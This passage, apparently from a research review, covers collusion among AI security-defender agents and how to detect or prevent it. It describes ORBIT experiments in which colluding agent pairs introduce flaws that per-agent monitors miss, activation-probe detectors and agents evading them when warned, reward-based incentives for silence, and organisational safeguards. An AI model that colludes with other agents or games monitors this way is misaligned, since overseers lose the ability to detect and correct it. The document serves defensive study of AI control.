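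Most of the experiments also gave defenders little reason to collude. The CAGE 4 teams trained on a shared reward, and teams such as AIDA had one agent in each role and did not score agents separately. Deployments could create stronger incentives, but organisations have published few details about how their agents work together, and people still approve many of the agents' actions.

The examples closest to collusion are the truck convoy's pre-blocking and the attack alert that AIDA's agents agreed to dismiss. A faulty reward explains the pre-blocking and an incomplete search explains the dismissed alert, so neither required some agents to coordinate against their assigned objective.

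Researchers could test for collusion directly by turning the reporting example into an experiment. They could train pairs of defenders with separate scores, reward each defender for reporting the other's errors, and let the defenders in only half of the pairs see whether their partner had reported them. If silence became common only in the pairs that could see reports, each defender's silence would probably depend on the other's behaviour. Researchers could then make one defender in a silent pair report an error and see whether the other retaliated. For comparison, they would also need to force harmless changes in a defender's behaviour, since the pricing agents responded in much the same way to a price cut and a price increase.

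## What can detect or prevent collusion among defenders?

Checking defenders' actions one at a time detects collusion poorly, because each action can be reasonable by itself. In tests published in September 2026, two monitors that worked well against a compromised agent gave no measurable protection against a colluding pair. Detectors that read a model's internal state have done much better in experiments, but they mostly detect that an agent has been told to collude. Organisations can also make collusion harder or less rewarding, though most of these measures are supported only by reasoning and indirect evidence.

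### Two closures that look reasonable alone

In the fake-login example, suppose defender A sees an odd script on the workstation and defender B sees a few failed logins on the file server. Before either sign appeared, the chance that an attacker had the account was 1% (odds of 1:99), and each sign is four times as likely if an attacker has it. Either sign alone raises the odds to 4:99, or about 4%, which is below the 5% break-even point in the earlier restore example. So A closes its alert with the note "administrators use this tool every week", and B closes its own with "mistyped password". A reviewer who reads only one of these notes has no good reason to object. But if the two signs are independent, together they raise the odds to 16:99, or about 14%, and the defenders should have kept both alerts open.

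Honest defenders that can't see each other's alerts could make the same mistake. It is collusion if A and B both knew about the two alerts and agreed to close them separately, perhaps because each earns points for closed alerts. A check on the pair would catch the mistake either way, and a log of what each defender had read would help show whether they colluded.

Checking combinations of alerts takes more work than checking each alert alone. A SOC that closes 1,000 alerts a day would have 499,500 possible pairs to check. A program could compare only alerts that involve the same account or machine. If the 1,000 alerts fell into 250 separate groups of four, it would have 1,500 pairs to check, but it would miss collusion over alerts that share neither.

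### The ORBIT tests

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for testing attacks and defences on teams of language-model agents. It has separate settings for the team's structure, the task, the attack and the defence, so researchers can change one and keep the rest fixed. The tasks cover web browsing, coding, desktop computer use, customer service and the allocation of shared resources, but none is set in a SOC.

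The most informative comparison uses coding. Several GPT-5.4 agents each fix a different bug in the same code base. In one version, a compromised agent also tries to add a security flaw. In the other, two colluding agents each make a change that is harmless alone but creates a flaw in combination with the other's. Hagag and colleagues ran both versions on the same 50 tasks and tried four defences:

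- A security prompt warns the agents about possible attacks.
- A monitor, the smaller model GPT-5 Nano, rates each message and tool call for suspicion from 0 to 1 and blocks anything rated 0.5 or higher. It receives no earlier messages or actions.
- A guardian works the same way but also receives the history of the agent it is checking.
- A dual-model design gives each agent a second model with no tools. The second model reads untrusted material, such as the contents of files, and the model that acts receives only a summary.

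| Defence | Compromised agent succeeded | Colluding pair succeeded | Bugs fixed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Security prompt | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |
| Dual-model design | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |

The monitor and the guardian each cut the compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points (95% interval 46 to 74), but none of the four defences measurably reduced collusion. The monitor may have helped a little against collusion, since the interval for its effect runs from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. But the same proportional reduction as against the compromised agent would have cut the colluding pair's success rate from 30% to 5%, a larger drop than the interval allows.

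The likely reason is that neither defence compared the two agents. The monitor judged one action at a time, and the guardian judged one agent's history. The paper also lists what the defences should block for three kinds of attack, none of which is collusion. The result is therefore good evidence against relying on agent-by-agent checks, but a monitor that received both agents' changes together might do much better. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) describes a similar result from Makins and colleagues, in which attacks divided among several copies of a model got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

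The monitor also wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of the tasks with no attack. The agents usually found another way to do the work, so the share of bugs they fixed didn't clearly change. A false block could do more harm in cyber defence, for example by delaying a defender's request to isolate a machine. Raising the blocking threshold to 0.9 cut false blocks from 27 to 3, but the compromised agent then succeeded in 30% of tasks.

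Even with no attack, the dual-model design reduced the share of bugs fixed by about 9 percentage points (95% interval 4.5 to 14) because the summaries left out useful detail. In a small web-browsing test, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 90.5% to 80.8% with this design, but the drop could be due to chance.

These results may overstate how well the defences work, because the attacks used fixed instructions and a real attacker could adapt. ORBIT also includes the software-allocation task from *COLOSSEUM*. Coalitions gained no measurable advantage in that task even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence prevents collusion.

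### Outcomes, messages and internal activations

A monitor can examine what a team decided, what its members wrote, or what was happening inside their models. Mohsin and Rahman compared all three on simulated committees of three to eight agents. Each committee discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 episodes, some agents had a private instruction to steer the vote towards the unsupported option without being noticed. Another 1,900 episodes had no collusion.

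The table shows the share of collusion attempts that each detector caught before the vote, with each detector set to raise a false alarm in 1% of the episodes without collusion.

| Detector | What it uses | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any vote for the wrong option | Outcome | 0% |
| Two language-model judges | Public messages | 10% and 25% |
| Two trained text classifiers | Public messages | 18% and 20% |
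| The method of Rose and colleagues | Activations | 6% |
| A detector trained on harder examples | Activations | 86% |
| A detector trained on agents' own choices | Activations | 45% |

#### Auditing outcomes

The first rule detects nothing before the vote because there is no outcome yet. After the vote, it separates successful collusion from honest committees almost perfectly, but that only helps if the organisation can still reverse the decision. Its accuracy depends on honest agents rarely reaching the outcome that colluders want. Mohsin and Rahman repeated the test with boards that review code changes, where honest boards sometimes approve a flawed change too, and the rule caught only 15% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate.

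A SOC is more like the code-review boards, since honest defenders close most alerts and get some wrong, so an auditor would have to look for a pattern. Suppose an honest defender reports 80% of the wrong closures it can see, and an auditor finds five wrong closures by defender A that B could see but didn't report. If B were honest and its oversights were independent, the chance of it reporting none of the five would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If 2% of closures are wrong, finding five takes about 250 rechecks on average. The pattern shows that B isn't reporting A's errors, though B may just be careless or share A's blind spots. This audit can reveal B's silence even if the two defenders never discussed it.

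#### Reading messages

Messages can reveal a plan before anyone carries it out, but only if the agents write it where the monitor can read it. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the wrong option in public before the vote. To estimate how much the public discussion could reveal, Mohsin and Rahman built a detector based on every member's stated position in every round, and it caught 5% of attempts. The judges and text classifiers caught more but still missed at least three quarters. Because they did better than the detector, the wording must contain signs of collusion beyond the stated positions.

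Agents vary widely in how openly they collude. Rose and colleagues tested their method in an environment where collusion developed without instructions, and the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. In another set of episodes that Mohsin and Rahman examined, agents discussed the collusion openly. A simple word-based classifier detected it fairly well, while Mohsin and Rahman's activation detector did no better than chance. A SOC that logs every channel its agents use can also read more than these monitors could, since they had no access to the committees' private channels.

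#### Reading activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A detector called a probe learns which patterns in them tend to accompany collusion. Rose and colleagues reduce each agent's activations **z** to a single score,

*s* = **z** · **d**,

where **d** is the direction that best separates colluding agents from honest ones in the training data. The monitor then combines the scores for the team. It can take the highest one, or, if it assumes there are two colluders in a team of four, subtract the average of the lower two scores from the average of the higher two. With scores of 2.4, 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1, the first method gives 2.4 and the second gives 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0. No single method worked best in every test.

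Rose and colleagues trained their probes on committee discussions and tested them in new settings, using their NARCBench benchmark. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random collusive episode higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In a card game where colluders communicated covertly, the best method for each of four openly available models scored 0.99 to 1.00. Language models that read the transcripts couldn't distinguish collusion from honest play unless they were first given examples. The probes were only partly successful when agents colluded without being instructed to.

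### Instructions or decisions?

In a critique published in November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman argue that scores like these are misleading. In the earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by recognising the instruction. To check this, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction along with a note saying they had decided to refuse. Rose and colleagues' method couldn't tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A second published method, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt because its code isn't public, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

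The detector that caught 86% of attempts was trained on examples that included agents that refused to collude, and it separated them perfectly from colluders (AUROC 1.00). When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages and ran the same public messages through the model again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less with code review and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80. The detector therefore relies mostly, though not entirely, on the instruction.

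Mohsin and Rahman also gave agents an identical instruction and let each one choose whether to follow it. A probe trained on those choices can't rely on the instruction, because every agent had it. The probe kept an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed, which suggests that activations contain some trace of the decision. It would still be a weak alarm. If one investigation in 1,000 involved collusion, then in 10,000 investigations the probe would catch four or five of the ten cases and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 23 would be real.

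A detector that recognises instructions could still be useful to a SOC. If an attacker has slipped an instruction into a defender's input, the SOC would want to know even if the defender refused it. But automatically quarantining every flagged defender would also remove those that refused. The detector would miss two defenders that learned to stay silent because their scores rewarded it, since there would be no instruction to detect.

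One of Mohsin and Rahman's tests comes closer to that case. They trained some agents to steer the vote, without mentioning that goal in any prompt. The detector distinguished these agents from honestly trained ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995). But at its original alarm threshold, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the comparison episodes, so an organisation would have to reset the threshold using honest activity. The training examples came from agents that had been told to collude, so the test doesn't show that probes would recognise collusion that agents had developed themselves.

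Probes also need access to the model's internals. A SOC that uses a commercial model over the internet usually lacks this access, so the model's provider would have to run the probe. The detectors work less well on agents that know about them. In one test, warning agents that a monitor was reading their activations reduced the share of attempts caught from 87% to 71%.

### Organisational measures

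Lazer and colleagues argue that most existing security controls assume AI systems that run briefly, have a narrow job or work under close supervision. Agents that run continuously and coordinate with each other don't fit those assumptions. Hagag and colleagues point readers to a threat-modelling guide for multi-agent systems from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Such a guide can help an organisation list what might go wrong, but the organisation needs experiments to learn which measures work.

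Separation of duties means that the agent proposing an action can't also approve it. One compromised defender then can't act alone, and a coalition has to include both the proposer and the approver. ORBIT's customer-service tasks include teams like this, such as one agent that drafts and another that reviews, but Hagag and colleagues report no results for those teams. The best evidence is indirect and comes from *COLOSSEUM*, where coalitions that didn't include the agent controlling the supplies often failed.

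Separation is weaker if the same two defenders always work together. In the earlier reporting game, a fixed pair can sustain silence when the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. Suppose the organisation instead pairs six defenders at random in each round, so two that have agreed to stay silent meet in only one round in five. Breaking the agreement still gains 2 points immediately, but it now loses an average of only 0.4 points in each later round instead of 2. Silence lasts only if

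0.4 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 2,

which means δ is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. This protection disappears if all six join the agreement and punish anyone who breaks it. The pricing experiments support changing partners, since high prices collapsed when agents met unfamiliar ones. But defenders that trained as a team might also coordinate less well after a change.

Using different models to act and to review addresses shared blind spots and makes a reviewer less likely to favour reasoning like its own. ORBIT's monitor shows that a smaller, different model can review individual actions well. Hagag and colleagues didn't compare it with a reviewer that used the same model as the agents, so the benefit of using a different model is still unmeasured. The monitor failed against collusion, which shows that a different model isn't enough if it receives only one agent's work.

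Changing the scores addresses the incentive to collude. In the reporting game, a report earns 2 points and being reported costs 4. If a report earns *b* points instead, with *b* between 1 and 4, silence can last only when

δ ≥ *b* ÷ 4.

At *b* = 4, two defenders that report each other earn 3 points each, the same as if both stayed silent, so neither can punish the other by reporting it. A higher reward would let the pair gain by making errors for each other to report. Someone independent would also have to confirm each report, or defenders could earn points by making false ones. These results are calculated from invented scores, and the defender studies described so far don't test them. Forbidding collusion seems less promising. Rose and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Syrnikov and colleagues, which found that prohibitions alone don't prevent collusion when agents are under pressure to optimise.

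Limiting channels makes it harder for defenders to reach an agreement and to notice when someone breaks it. Pricing agents learned to compete when they couldn't observe each other's prices, so hiding who reported an error may help, at least in a team too large for the others to guess. In ORBIT, the dual-model design's summaries may have removed messages between the colluding agents, whose success fell from 30% to 24%, but that fall could easily be chance. Defenders also need channels for legitimate warnings, so recording messages will often be better than blocking them. The attack on Hugging Face shows that an organisation also has to look for channels it didn't create.

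Action budgets limit how much damage a coalition can do by restoring machines or changing firewalls. They don't stop two defenders from hiding each other's errors, because staying silent uses no actions. A shared team budget could even help a coalition, which could use it up and leave the honest defenders unable to respond. Silva tested such limits but did not study collusion, and the restrained team defended the network poorly.

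Audits and checks on pairs of closures depend on logs. The logs should record what each defender had read as well as what it did, and defenders shouldn't be able to alter them. At one minute each, the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack would take one person about 1,170 hours to read, so organisations will need software to search the logs, preferably using a model that didn't take part in the events under investigation.

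Human approval can stop a damaging action even if every agent supports it. It helps less with wrongly closed alerts, because a SOC that asks a person to approve each closure loses most of the time automation saves. A person who approves proposals one at a time also misses what ORBIT's monitor misses. In the fake-login example, an analyst would need to see both closures together, with a note that they involve the same account.
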